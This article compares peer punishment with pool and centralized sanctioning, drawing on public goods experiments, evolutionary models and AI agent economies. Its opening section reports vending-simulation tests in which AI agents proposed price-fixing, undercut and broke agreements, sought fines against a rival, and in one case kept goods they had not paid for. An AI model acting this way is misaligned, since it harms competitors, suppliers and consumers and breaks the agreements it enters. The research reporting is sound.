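# Centralized sanctioning institutions versus peer punishment in AI agent economies

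## What are peer punishment and centralized sanctioning, and who pays for them?

Peer punishment and centralized sanctioning are two ways for a group to penalize members who break its rules. In peer punishment, individual members pay to impose losses on rule-breakers, while in centralized sanctioning they leave this to a common fund or a single enforcer. Researchers have studied such arrangements since the 1980s, mostly in laboratory games with people and in mathematical models of evolution. The subject now bears on AI agents too, because they are beginning to buy, sell and bargain with one another. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision.

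In a simulation published in July 2026 by the AI testing company Andon Labs, three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) each ran a vending machine on the same San Francisco street for a simulated year and tried to make the most money. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

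After its water sales fell to zero overnight, Opus could retaliate itself, at some cost to its own margin, or ask for a penalty by writing to the "management" address that the simulation provided. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Opus sent Sol an angry email, declined to report it, and later matched the $2.14 price. Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified. Management replied to every message by acknowledging the report and saying it might or might not act, but it never acted.

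The disputed rule was a price-fixing agreement, which a real competition authority would want to break up. Opus was also not much of a victim, since Vending Times (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Opus in the test, two by Sol and one by Kimi. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a clearer offence, in which the newer GPT-6 Sol kept goods it did not pay for. The cheated supplier could likewise retaliate or go to someone with authority over the market.

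*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. An AI agent economy, a slightly wider term, is any setting in which AI agents acting for different people or firms (their principals) trade, compete or share resources. In one of the paper's examples, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their assistants bid for it through a third agent, and one assistant gives way in return for a payment that it can spend on its user's next request. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, an AI agent economy will arise by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. Since agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to supervise them in real time, so guardrails have to be in place in advance.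 One kind of guardrail is a sanction, which is any penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a suspension or removal from the market.

### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on the two arrangements comes from the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they paid in. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the earnings of player *i* as

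πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na

Here *y* is the money each player starts with, *gᵢ* is what player *i* contributes, *n* is the number of players, and *a* is what every player gets back for each token in the pot. The two inequalities create the dilemma. Each token contributed returns more than a token to the group, because *na* is above 1, but less than a token to the player who gave it, because *a* is below 1. A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do.

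Fehr and Gächter set *n* = 4, *y* = 20 and *a* = 0.4, which amounts to multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it four ways. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) uses the same numbers. If all four players contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player gets 24 from it. The three contributors end with 24, while the free rider, who shares the common benefit without contributing, ends with 44. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20.

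Free riding therefore earns 12 tokens more than contributing, however many others contribute, because a free rider keeps 20 tokens and gives up only the 8 that contributing them would have returned from the pot. Trust in a marketplace works similarly. All sellers, including dishonest ones, profit when buyers trust the market, but each seller gives up something by being honest.

### The second-order free-rider problem

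Peer punishment adds a second stage to the game. After seeing what everyone contributed, each player can spend tokens to reduce the earnings of any other player. In Pfattheicher and Keller's experiment, each token spent removes 3 from the target. *Internal vs. External* (2026), a study of how language-model agents arrive at rules, uses the same rate in its public goods game.

If one of the three contributors spends 5 tokens to punish the free rider, the free rider loses 15 and drops from 44 to 29. That is 3 less than the free rider would have earned by contributing, so a player who expects this punishment will contribute. (Spending 4 tokens would remove exactly the 12 gained by free riding and leave the free rider indifferent.) The punisher drops from 24 to 19, while the two contributors who did not punish still have 24.

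Those two are second-order free riders, who contribute to the common good but leave the cost of punishing to others. They broke no rule of the original game, and they finish ahead of the one player who enforced it. If every contributor reasons as they do, nobody punishes and free riding becomes profitable again. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem by calling the sanctioning system itself a public good.

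Playing again with the same people reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the fine persuades the free rider to contribute in the next round. The punisher then earns 19 + 32 = 51 over the two rounds, compared with 48 if nobody had punished and the free rider had contributed nothing in either round. The two bystanders earn 56 each. So each contributor would rather punish than have nobody do it, but would most like another contributor to do it. If the experimenter reshuffles the groups between rounds, as Pfattheicher and Keller did and as Fehr and Gächter did in some of their sessions, the punisher loses 5 tokens and any improvement in the free rider's conduct benefits strangers. Players who cared only about money would never punish under those conditions, yet many people do.

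The burden on punishers depends on the price of punishment. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, included a condition in which each token spent on punishment removed only one token from the target. At that price, a lone punisher in the worked example would have to spend 13 tokens to make free riding worse than contributing, and would end with 11. In Fehr and Gächter's schedule, each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings, and additional points became more expensive, with the total cost rising from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. A lone punisher on that schedule pays 4 tokens for three points, which is enough to reduce the free rider's earnings from 44 to 30.8. Three contributors who assign one point each achieve the same reduction for 1 token apiece, but they have to be able to count on one another to punish.

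Free riders may punish low contributors about as much as more cooperative players do. Weber and colleagues first identified players who gave nothing however much the others gave, then had them play a single round with punishment. These free riders spent an average of 1.38 units punishing people who had contributed less than they had. Players who match others' contributions spent 1.14, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 22 free riders in the punishment condition, the comparison could have missed a moderate gap, but it is evidence against the idea that enforcement always falls to the most cooperative members. The incentives, at least, are the same for AI agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an experiment with language-model agents, describes a second-order dilemma in which sanctions can raise cooperation but each one costs the agent that imposes it.

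The obvious remedy is to punish those who do not help pay for punishment, which is called second-order punishment. In the example, the punisher could spend 2 more tokens on punishing each bystander. Each bystander would lose 6 tokens and end with 18, one less than if they had punished the free rider themselves. But this would cost the punisher another 4 tokens, leaving 15. A player who punished only the free rider would save those 4 tokens, so someone would have to pay again to deter players from doing that. Nothing in the game stops this sequence, which Sigmund and colleagues call an infinite regress.

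They also point to a problem separate from cost. When everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so contributors who would punish a free rider look the same as those who would not. The share of members willing to punish can then shrink without the group noticing until a free rider appears and nobody acts.

### Peers, funds and designated enforcers

Punishment arrangements differ in who decides, who pays and when they pay. The two forms of centralized sanctioning are pool punishment and designated enforcers. Some economists call these "formal" sanctions and peer punishment "informal".

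| Arrangement | Who decides on the punishment | Who pays for it | When they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Each member separately | The member who punishes | After the offence, and only if there is one |
| Pool punishment | The fund, under rules that apply to all | Every member who pays into the fund | Before anyone knows whether there will be an offence |
| Designated enforcer | One member or outside body that alone holds the power | The enforcer, or the members through fees | After the offence if the enforcer bears the cost, before it if members pay a standing fee |

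Sigmund and colleagues liken pool punishment to paying towards a police force. In a hypothetical extension of the example, each of the four players gets 2 extra tokens, which they can keep or pay into a fund before the game starts. The fund imposes losses at the same rate of 3 for 1. If all four pay, the fund holds 8 tokens and can take up to 24 from offenders, more than enough to deter any one player from free riding. If all four then contribute to the pot as well, each ends with 32 tokens, compared with 34 without the fund, because the group has spent 8 tokens on the fund even though there was nobody to punish. Peer punishment costs nothing in a round where everyone contributes, so a fund looks more wasteful.

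The fund can end the regress by punishing members who don't pay into it. A member who contributes 20 tokens to the pot but pays nothing into the fund would otherwise end with 34 tokens, while the others have 32. The refusal is visible before the game starts, even if nobody free rides on the pot. The fund can then spend one token to take 3 from that member, more than the 2 saved by refusing. No member has to volunteer to punish, because the same payments cover punishing both free riders and non-payers. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, the fund's success against peer punishment depends on whether it punishes non-payers.

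In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran what Sigmund and colleagues identify as the first public goods experiment with punishment. His players decided whether to pay into a punishment fund before they decided how much to give to the public good. Most later experiments used peer punishment instead.

When a group has a designated enforcer, its members no longer need to decide among themselves who will punish. In laboratory experiments, the enforcer can be one player in each group. *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* reports an experiment at the University of Michigan that compared 27 four-person groups with peer punishment to 28 groups with a leader. In a market, the natural candidate is the company that runs the platform. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on reputation in AI agent markets, notes that platform operators can suspend or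 exclude participants, keep records of their transactions and require verified means of payment.

Who pays for centralized enforcement depends on how the enforcer is funded. An enforcer that covers its own costs can't leave the job to others, but it may still choose to do nothing to save money. If the members pay it a regular fee, the arrangement is a punishment fund with a hired enforcer. Sigmund and colleagues note that many small-scale societies do this, citing Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) on communities that finance their own enforcement for mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries.

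Members can also share the work of enforcement with a central mechanism. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents report one another and a central mechanism removes offenders from the group. This allows agents to falsely report others that broke no rule. The names researchers give their designs are a poor guide to who holds the power. *Corrupted by Reasoning* lets its agents join a "Sanctioning Institution", but its members pay to sanction each other individually, which is peer punishment.

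Any of these powers can be used against the wrong target. Peers sometimes punish people who contributed, which is called antisocial punishment (or, in some papers, perverse punishment), and the people they punish may retaliate with counter-punishment. When only one enforcer can punish, it is safe from such retaliation, but this also means that members cannot penalize it for taking bribes or picking on the innocent. In a preprint of their paper, Sigmund and colleagues list "who guards the guardians" among the questions their model leaves out.

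## How well does peer punishment work among people?

If players cared only about money, the option to punish would make no difference to what they contribute. Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction in early 1996 with 112 students at the University of Zurich. Each student played the public goods game in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. "Partners" stayed in the same group throughout, while "strangers" were reshuffled by computer, 24 people at a time, into new groups before every round. Everyone knew which round would be the last. The screen listed the other players' contributions in a new random order every round, so even partners could not build up a reputation.

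The students contributed far more when they could punish one another. The table gives their average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Among partners, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Strangers also contributed much more under punishment, but they never settled on a common amount. The most common contribution in their last round with punishment was 15 tokens, which only 14% chose.

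The threat of punishment raised contributions before anyone carried it out. When punishment became available halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, and they dropped just as quickly when the experimenters took it away.

Strangers had a tiny chance of meeting again, which might have given them a selfish reason to punish. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions in which no player met any other twice, and contributions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary strangers. Sigmund (2007) describes their second experiment, published in 2002. Groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the first half and rose quickly in the second, even when players knew they would never see the same person again.

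Anger may explain why players punish low contributors. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people outside the experiment to imagine that they and two others had each contributed between 14 and 18 francs, and that they then met a fourth person who had contributed 2. The median anger rating was 6 on a seven-point scale. It fell to 4 when the first three had contributed only 3 to 7 francs.

Most punishment went to low contributors. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the rest of the group received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to cut that round's earnings by about two thirds. Partners were punished 125 times for contributing less than all their tokens, and in 89% of those cases they gave more in the next round.

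In *Punishment*, a review of the field, Raihani and Bshary (2019) doubt that this last figure shows an effect of punishment. Many people contribute more when they see others contributing more, and the analysis did not separate that response from the effect of the fine. In two-player experiments that did separate them, punishment had no additional effect on cheats, and in some studies it made them less cooperative. This is a fair objection to the idea that a fine reforms the person who pays it, but it weakens the main result less, because contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had paid a fine.

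### What punishment costs the group

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In the worked example, a contributor spends 5 tokens to make the free rider lose 15, so the group is 20 tokens poorer. If the free rider then contributes everything, the group's earnings rise from 116 to 128 tokens a round, and it recovers its loss in the second round of full contributions. If the game ends sooner, or the free rider needs a second fine, the group might have done better to tolerate the free riding.

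In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. Partner groups with punishment were ahead from the fourth round and earned about 20% more by the end. Stranger groups with punishment were ahead only in the last two rounds, by about 10% at the end. Part of this gain came from collapsing cooperation in the groups without punishment, which lowered the earnings used for comparison.

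Engelmann and Nikiforakis report that other experiments of similar length have often found lower group earnings with punishment. They contrast these with a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, which kept the same groups together for 50 rounds and found that punishment raised both contributions and earnings. Over 50 rounds, a group has time to recover what it spent on establishing the threat of punishment.

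Raising the harm done per token spent on punishment deters more free riding, but it also destroys more money each time someone punishes. If each token spent takes 3 tokens from the punished player, the group loses 4 in all, compared with 2 if it takes only 1. Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both the cost of punishing and the size of the fine, and found that players kept up cooperation only when punishing was cheap and the fine was large. Those groups also earned the least, because fines destroyed more than the extra cooperation added.

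Fehr and Gächter's fines were a percentage of earnings, so the same payment took more from a free rider than from a contributor. One point removed 4.4 tokens from a free rider who had earned 44, and 2.4 from a contributor who had earned 24. Raihani and Bshary see a further problem in any design where the target loses more than the punisher pays. A player who spends 1 token to remove 3 gains 2 tokens relative to the target, whether or not the target contributed, so someone who wants to finish ahead of the others has a reason to punish contributors too.

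### Retaliation and antisocial punishment

Players in Zurich did not learn who had punished them, and the round ended before they could respond. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could punish their punishers. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish.

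People who deal with each other for a long time have plenty of chances for revenge. When Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran a long game that allowed retaliation, groups with punishment did not systematically earn more than groups without it. The benefit of punishment in the 50-round experiment may therefore depend on a rule against retaliation, which few real groups could enforce.

Players who don't know who punished them can also take revenge by punishing the most likely suspects, who are usually the high contributors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The researchers counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as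 the punisher. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens in half the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some the increase was only weakly significant, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in different cities punished free riders about equally hard, but differed much more in how often they punished people who had contributed as much as themselves or more. Cities with more of this antisocial punishment had lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Across 273 groups, each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with 1.3 to 2.2 fewer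 tokens contributed, depending on whether the analysis controlled for differences between cities. Each extra point of punishment for free riding was associated with only about half a token more.

Revenge seems to be a large part of the explanation. With all the cities pooled, Herrmann and colleagues found that players did more antisocial punishing after a round in which they had been punished. They also found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

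These are correlations among 16 groups of students, and the order of play may have affected some of the results. *The Seeds of Success* (Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi, 2023) reports another experiment in Istanbul, in which groups could punish from the start and punishment raised contributions significantly. After ten rounds of watching others free ride, a group may be too distrustful for punishment to help. But this can't be true everywhere, since six of the Zurich partner groups also played without punishment first, and all six contributed more as soon as it became available.

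If the link with the rule of law is real, Herrmann and colleagues' results suggest that peer punishment works better alongside effective courts and police than as a substitute for weak ones, and that peers punish the wrong people most where formal enforcement is poor. The researchers add that antisocial punishment gives modern societies a further reason to leave punishment to the state.

### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

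In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala objected to the lessons many researchers had drawn from these games. He accepted that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory, but he found little evidence in anthropological and historical records that communities depend on it. The institutions he examined kept the burden of sanctioning low.

Raihani and Bshary cite field studies that support him, in which people who had the chance to punish an offender often didn't. In the same laboratory games, people in small non-industrial societies are also less willing to pay to punish than Western students are. Students may punish so readily partly because the experiment gives them no other way to respond to a free rider.

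The usual reply is that people outside the laboratory still punish offenders, but in ways that demand less of the punisher. They gossip about offenders, refuse them help, stop dealing with them or expel them from the group. Fehr and Gächter describe how British mining communities treated strikebreakers in 1984. Neighbours boycotted cinemas and shops, football teams and choirs threw strikebreakers out, and chapel congregations made them sing on their own. The strikebreakers lost most of their social life, although each neighbour gave up very little. People sometimes punish even when it demands a lot of them. In their working paper, Fehr and Gächter describe the American fuel shortage of 1979, when drivers got into fistfights over queue-jumping and someone shot a motorist dead for it.

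This reply largely agrees with Guala, who also thought that communities prefer low-cost sanctions. They still disagree about whether a game in which players pay to destroy tokens can measure those sanctions. The game probably overstates the cost of keeping order among people who can stop dealing with a cheat. But avoidance only works if people find out who cheated and have somebody else to deal with. Neighbours can also shun someone who did nothing wrong, so low-cost sanctions do not eliminate antisocial punishment.

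### When peer punishment pays

Most of these experiments changed one or two features of the game and held the rest constant, which makes it hard to tell which features matter most. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could see one another's earnings, and some could pay to reward other players. The researchers recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of the game, and each version with punishment had an otherwise identical counterpart without it. They fitted a statistical model to the first 320 versions and tested its predictions on 40 new ones.

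On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered earnings. The study scored earnings on a scale from 0, where nobody contributed, to 1, where everyone contributed everything and nobody punished. Groups without punishment scored 0.71 and groups with it scored 0.63. In the second set of games the gap was smaller (0.72 against 0.68) and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without punishments or rewards, a group's score equals the share of tokens it contributed, so the extra contributions should have added about 0.07. The score fell by 0.08 instead, which means that punishment lowered earnings by roughly twice as much as the extra contributions raised them.

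These averages depend on which versions of the game the researchers happened to draw. The groups also had less to gain than those in Zurich, where, without punishment, partners contributed only 38% of their tokens and strangers 19%. The spread across versions is more informative than the averages. In the second set of games, where each version had at least eight runs, punishment raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81 in the most favourable version and cut it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the least favourable.

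To see which features drove these differences, Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the data on one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on earnings when punishment is available |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Raises them |
| Tokens start in the common pot and players withdraw them | 18% | Raises them if players can withdraw any amount, lowers them if the choice is all or nothing |
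| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can chat |
| Players can pay to reward others | 4.6% | Raises them |
| Harm done per token spent on punishment | About 0 | No clear effect |

Chat matters more than three times as much as any other feature. The study did not test why, but Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players use it to agree on what everyone should contribute and to coordinate punishment, so that they don't fine one free rider too heavily or leave another unpunished. Talking may also prevent some of the arbitrary and vengeful punishment that did much harm in other experiments.

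Alsobay and colleagues' results qualify the lesson of the 50-round experiment. In their games, which lasted up to 30 rounds, extra time made punishment more worthwhile only for groups that could talk. The benefit was also weaker when players could see one another's earnings. Such players can see that those who leave punishing to others earn more, and may more easily work out whom to retaliate against.

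The negligible effect of the harm-to-cost ratio is harder to reconcile with Egas and Riedl, who found that the ratio determined whether cooperation survived. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may reflect quirks of the first set of games here. But the model predicted earnings, so the two results could both hold if harsher fines increase contributions and destroy correspondingly more money.

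Experience with the subject did little to help people predict the result of a particular game. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict earnings in the new games, and none of them did better than the model. The academics' average forecast was hardly more accurate than guessing the average result for every game.

Peer punishment is most likely to raise a group's earnings when the group stays together long enough to recover its early losses and can discuss what its rules require. Members also need to leave contributors alone and accept fines without retaliating, which is much more common in some populations than in others. They must also be able to see who broke the rules. In the six-person game in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017), players had a 20%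 chance of seeing any given choice wrongly, and groups earned less when they could punish than when they could not.

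## When does pool punishment beat peer punishment in evolutionary models?

Even a long laboratory experiment lasts only about 50 rounds. Over longer periods, members can see that those who leave punishment to others earn more, and may start to copy them. Evolutionary game theory models this process as the spread of higher-earning strategies through a population. Sigmund and colleagues used such a model to compare peer punishment with pool punishment, in which members pay into a fund that punishes on their behalf. Pool punishment won if the fund also fined members who didn't pay into it, and peer punishment won otherwise.

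### The five strategies

In the model, *N* players are repeatedly drawn at random from a population of *M* and offered a public goods game. Each contributor pays *c*, which is multiplied by *r* and divided among the other players in the group. Contributors therefore get nothing back from their own contribution, whereas in the Zurich experiment they got back 40%. Every player follows one of five strategies. In the table, *n* is the number of players who take part and *k* is the number of other players who contribute.

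| Strategy | What the player does | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute only | Contributes but never pays for punishment | *rck*/(*n* − 1) − *c* |
| Free ride | Takes part but pays nothing | *rck*/(*n* − 1) − fines |
| Stay out | Does something else for a fixed income | *σ* |
| Pool-punish | Contributes, and pays a fee *G* into the fund beforehand | *rck*/(*n* − 1) − *c* − *G* |
| Peer-punish | Contributes, then pays *γ* to fine each free rider | *rck*/(*n* − 1) − *c* − *γ* × (number of free riders) |

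A free rider loses *B* for every pool punisher in the group and *β* for every peer punisher. With second-order punishment, anyone who contributed but paid no fee to the fund, including peer punishers, also loses *B* for every pool punisher.

In the paper's main example, *M* = 100, *N* = 5, *r* = 3, *c* = 1 and *σ* = 1, and *G*, *B*, *γ* and *β* are all 0.7. If all five players contribute and nobody pays for punishment, each earns 2. If all five free ride, each earns 0. Since staying out earns 1, the game is worth joining only when most players contribute.

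From time to time a player compares earnings with another player chosen at random, and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*s*(*Pⱼ* − *Pᵢ*)])

Here *Pᵢ* is the player's average earnings, *Pⱼ* is the other player's, and *s* measures how closely imitation follows earnings. If the two earn the same, the probability is one half. If *s* is very large, players always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less. The results below are for this case. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

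In this model, fines reduce free riding only because fined free riders earn less, so fewer players copy them. No free rider starts contributing because of the threat of a fine.

### Why players must be able to stay out

If everyone has to play, free riders take over in the long run under either kind of punishment. After that, a single punisher cannot restore cooperation. In a group with four free riders, a lone peer punisher loses 1 by contributing and 2.8 by punishing, ending with −3.8, while a lone pool punisher ends with −1.7. The free riders in those groups still earn 0.05 each, so nobody copies the punisher.

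The option to stay out lets a population escape from free riding. When most players free ride, those who stay out earn 1 instead of 0, and others copy them until hardly anyone plays. A player who then switches to contributing finds no partner and also earns 1. Players with equal earnings are equally likely to copy each other, so there is an even chance that a second contributor appears before the first one gives up. When the two meet, they earn 2 each, and others start to copy them.

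Without punishment, this recovery doesn't last. Free riders exploit the new contributors, players leave again, and the population cycles as in rock-paper-scissors. But punishers can also start a recovery from the same point, because two peer punishers who meet also earn 2 each, and two pool punishers earn 1.3 each.

The route to pool punishment through optional participation depends on chance events in a fairly small population. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, modelled an infinitely large population in which contributors also get back part of their own contribution. In that model, a few pool punishers could not establish themselves even when players were free to stay out. Pool punishment took hold once a second fund was added, which rewarded contributors and gave a bonus to those who paid for punishment.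 The reward fund then died out.

A market designer can avoid the difficulty by having a fund in place from the start. *Social Control and the Social Contract* (Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues, 2010) models a very large population where everyone must play and the fund fines non-payers. In this model, either everyone ends up paying or everyone free rides, depending on the starting point. The paper's formulas give a threshold for the example above. A free rider saves 1.7 (the contribution and the fee) and pays an average fine of 2.8 times the share of players who pay into the fund. If the population contains only payers and free riders, paying is therefore the better strategy when more than about 61% of players pay.

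### Why the fund outlasts peer punishment

The next table shows how often each strategy occurs in the long run when participation is optional and players rarely experiment. The percentages come from Sigmund and colleagues' formulas for a population of 100.

| Punishment available | Contribute only | Free ride | Stay out | Pool-punish | Peer-punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – |
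| Fund that ignores non-payers | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | – |
| Fund that fines non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Peer punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | – | 94% |
| Both, fund ignores non-payers | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Both, fund fines non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose four members of a group pay into the punishment fund and the fifth contributes to the public good but not to the fund. If the fund does not fine non-payers, the fifth member earns 2 and the others earn 1.3. More players then stop paying, and free riding becomes profitable again. If the fund fines non-payers, the fifth member loses 2.8 and ends with −0.8, so the others keep paying. A peer punisher who did not pay into the fund would receive the same fine.

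Peer punishment has no such protection, because second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, go unnoticed while everyone contributes. They earn the same payoff as peer punishers, 2, so they can replace them by chance. In a population of 100 with both kinds of punishment available, this happens after about 400 random experiments on average, even if peer punishers can also fine those who don't punish.

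Pool punishment replaces peer punishment indirectly, after peer punishment collapses. A single pool punisher among peer punishers earns less than they do because of the fee, so nobody copies that player. But peer punishment eventually collapses, and the population moves to free riding and then to staying out. Pool punishers are then about as likely as peer punishers to start the next recovery. Once everyone pays into the fund, it persists because no single player can gain by switching to another strategy.

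The fund beats peer punishment in that it lasts, but its members earn less. Sigmund and colleagues sum this up as "Efficiency is traded for stability." Averaged over the long run, including the collapses, players earn about 1.95 under peer punishment and 1.3 under the fund. Members spend a third of their income on the fund's fees, even though it has almost nobody to fine.

Pool punishment looks better when players experiment more. Sigmund and colleagues found that if about one strategy update in a hundred is random, peer punishers can no longer sustain cooperation, and most players stay out of the game and earn 1. Pool punishment survives much higher rates, so it should also give players higher incomes under those conditions. It has some appeal to real people too. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants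 chose a punishment fund when it fined non-payers.

### Players who deal only with their neighbours

In the models discussed so far, any player could meet and copy any other. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool punishment*, put players on a square grid, where they played with and copied only their four nearest neighbours. Nobody could stay out, and the fund did not fine non-payers. Under these rules, free riders always win in the model without a grid, but pool punishers often survived on the grid because clusters of punishers kept most of the benefits of cooperation among themselves and could push back the free riders at their borders.

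But pool punishers rarely took over the whole grid. In many of the simulations, players who contributed without funding punishment displaced pool punishers, pool punishers displaced free riders, and free riders displaced the non-funding contributors, so patches of each kept moving across the grid. Larger fines sometimes hurt pool punishers. In one case, they had the grid to themselves at a moderate fine, and raising the fine brought back the other two strategies. Heavy fines weaken free riders, the only players who can displace the non-funding contributors.

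*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) then added peer punishers to the grid, again without second-order punishment. When a peer punisher's fine was as large as the fund's, peer punishers drove out pool punishers, even though they had to pay separately for each free rider. Pool punishers survived only when the researchers cut both the cost and the fine of peer punishment to a quarter, and then only in some conditions.

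In some of those conditions, free riders took over the whole grid because both kinds of punishment were present. Pool punishers alone could have held off the free riders, but peer punishers spread among them because they didn't pay the fee. The peer punishers' own fines were too small to stop the free riders. Letting members punish each other alongside a fund therefore doesn't always strengthen enforcement.

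In both grid models, a single payer in a group is enough to fine all its free riders, so the fund never runs out of money. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) tracked the fund's balance, calculated as income from fees minus the cost of fining free riders and non-payers across the whole grid. The balance could stay positive only if the players who contributed without paying the fee died out, which required their fine to be larger than the fee.

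The threshold was very sharp. In one pair of simulations, the fee was 1 and non-payers were fined half as much as free riders. With a full fine of 1.99, non-payers lost slightly less than the fee and completely replaced the payers. With a full fine of 2.01, the payers replaced them. By contrast, under favourable conditions the fund could stay solvent with up to half the population free riding. So pool punishers on a grid may survive without second-order punishment, but they probably cannot keep the fund solvent without it.

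Perc's calculation assumes that every fine costs the fund as much as it takes from the offender, and that the fund keeps none of the money. A fund that kept its fines would stay solvent more easily, but whoever ran it would have a reason to fine people more often.

### Visible funds and cheaper funds

People who can see a police station may behave better before the police do anything. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) adds this effect to the model by telling players whether their group has a punishment fund before they decide whether to contribute. It also adds opportunists, who never pay the fee and contribute only if there is a fund. Punishment is easier to finance in this version, because one payer in a group is enough to fine each free rider 1.5.

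With these changes, pool punishment can emerge and last even if nobody can opt out and players who don't pay into the fund go unpunished for it. In a population of free riders, opportunists earn the same as everyone else and can spread by chance. A player who then pays the fee gets a whole group of opportunists to contribute, and earns 1.3 instead of 0.

Opportunists earn 2 whenever another member of their group pays, so they do better as payers become more common. The two strategies earn the same when about 77% of players are opportunists and 23% pay. About 73% of groups then have a fund and cooperate fully, while the rest contribute nothing. The average income is 1.3, the same as if everyone paid, because the groups without a fund lose as much as the opportunists save in fees.

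The standing cost also depends on how the fund charges its members. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, each payer adds a full fee of 0.7, regardless of how many others pay. Schoenmakers and colleagues find that average income rises to 1.65 if the fund instead costs each group 0.7 in total, shared among the payers. If the fund also fines non-payers, everyone pays 0.14 and earns 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. Most of the efficiency loss in the original model therefore comes from assuming that costs rise in proportion to membership. The cost of software that monitors a digital market may be closer to a fixed cost that members can share.

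In a version of the model where some players didn't know about the fund, roughly three quarters had to know about it for it to last. If a group needs several payers to finance an effective fine, a stable fund is most likely when fines are large relative to the fee and staying out is not very profitable.

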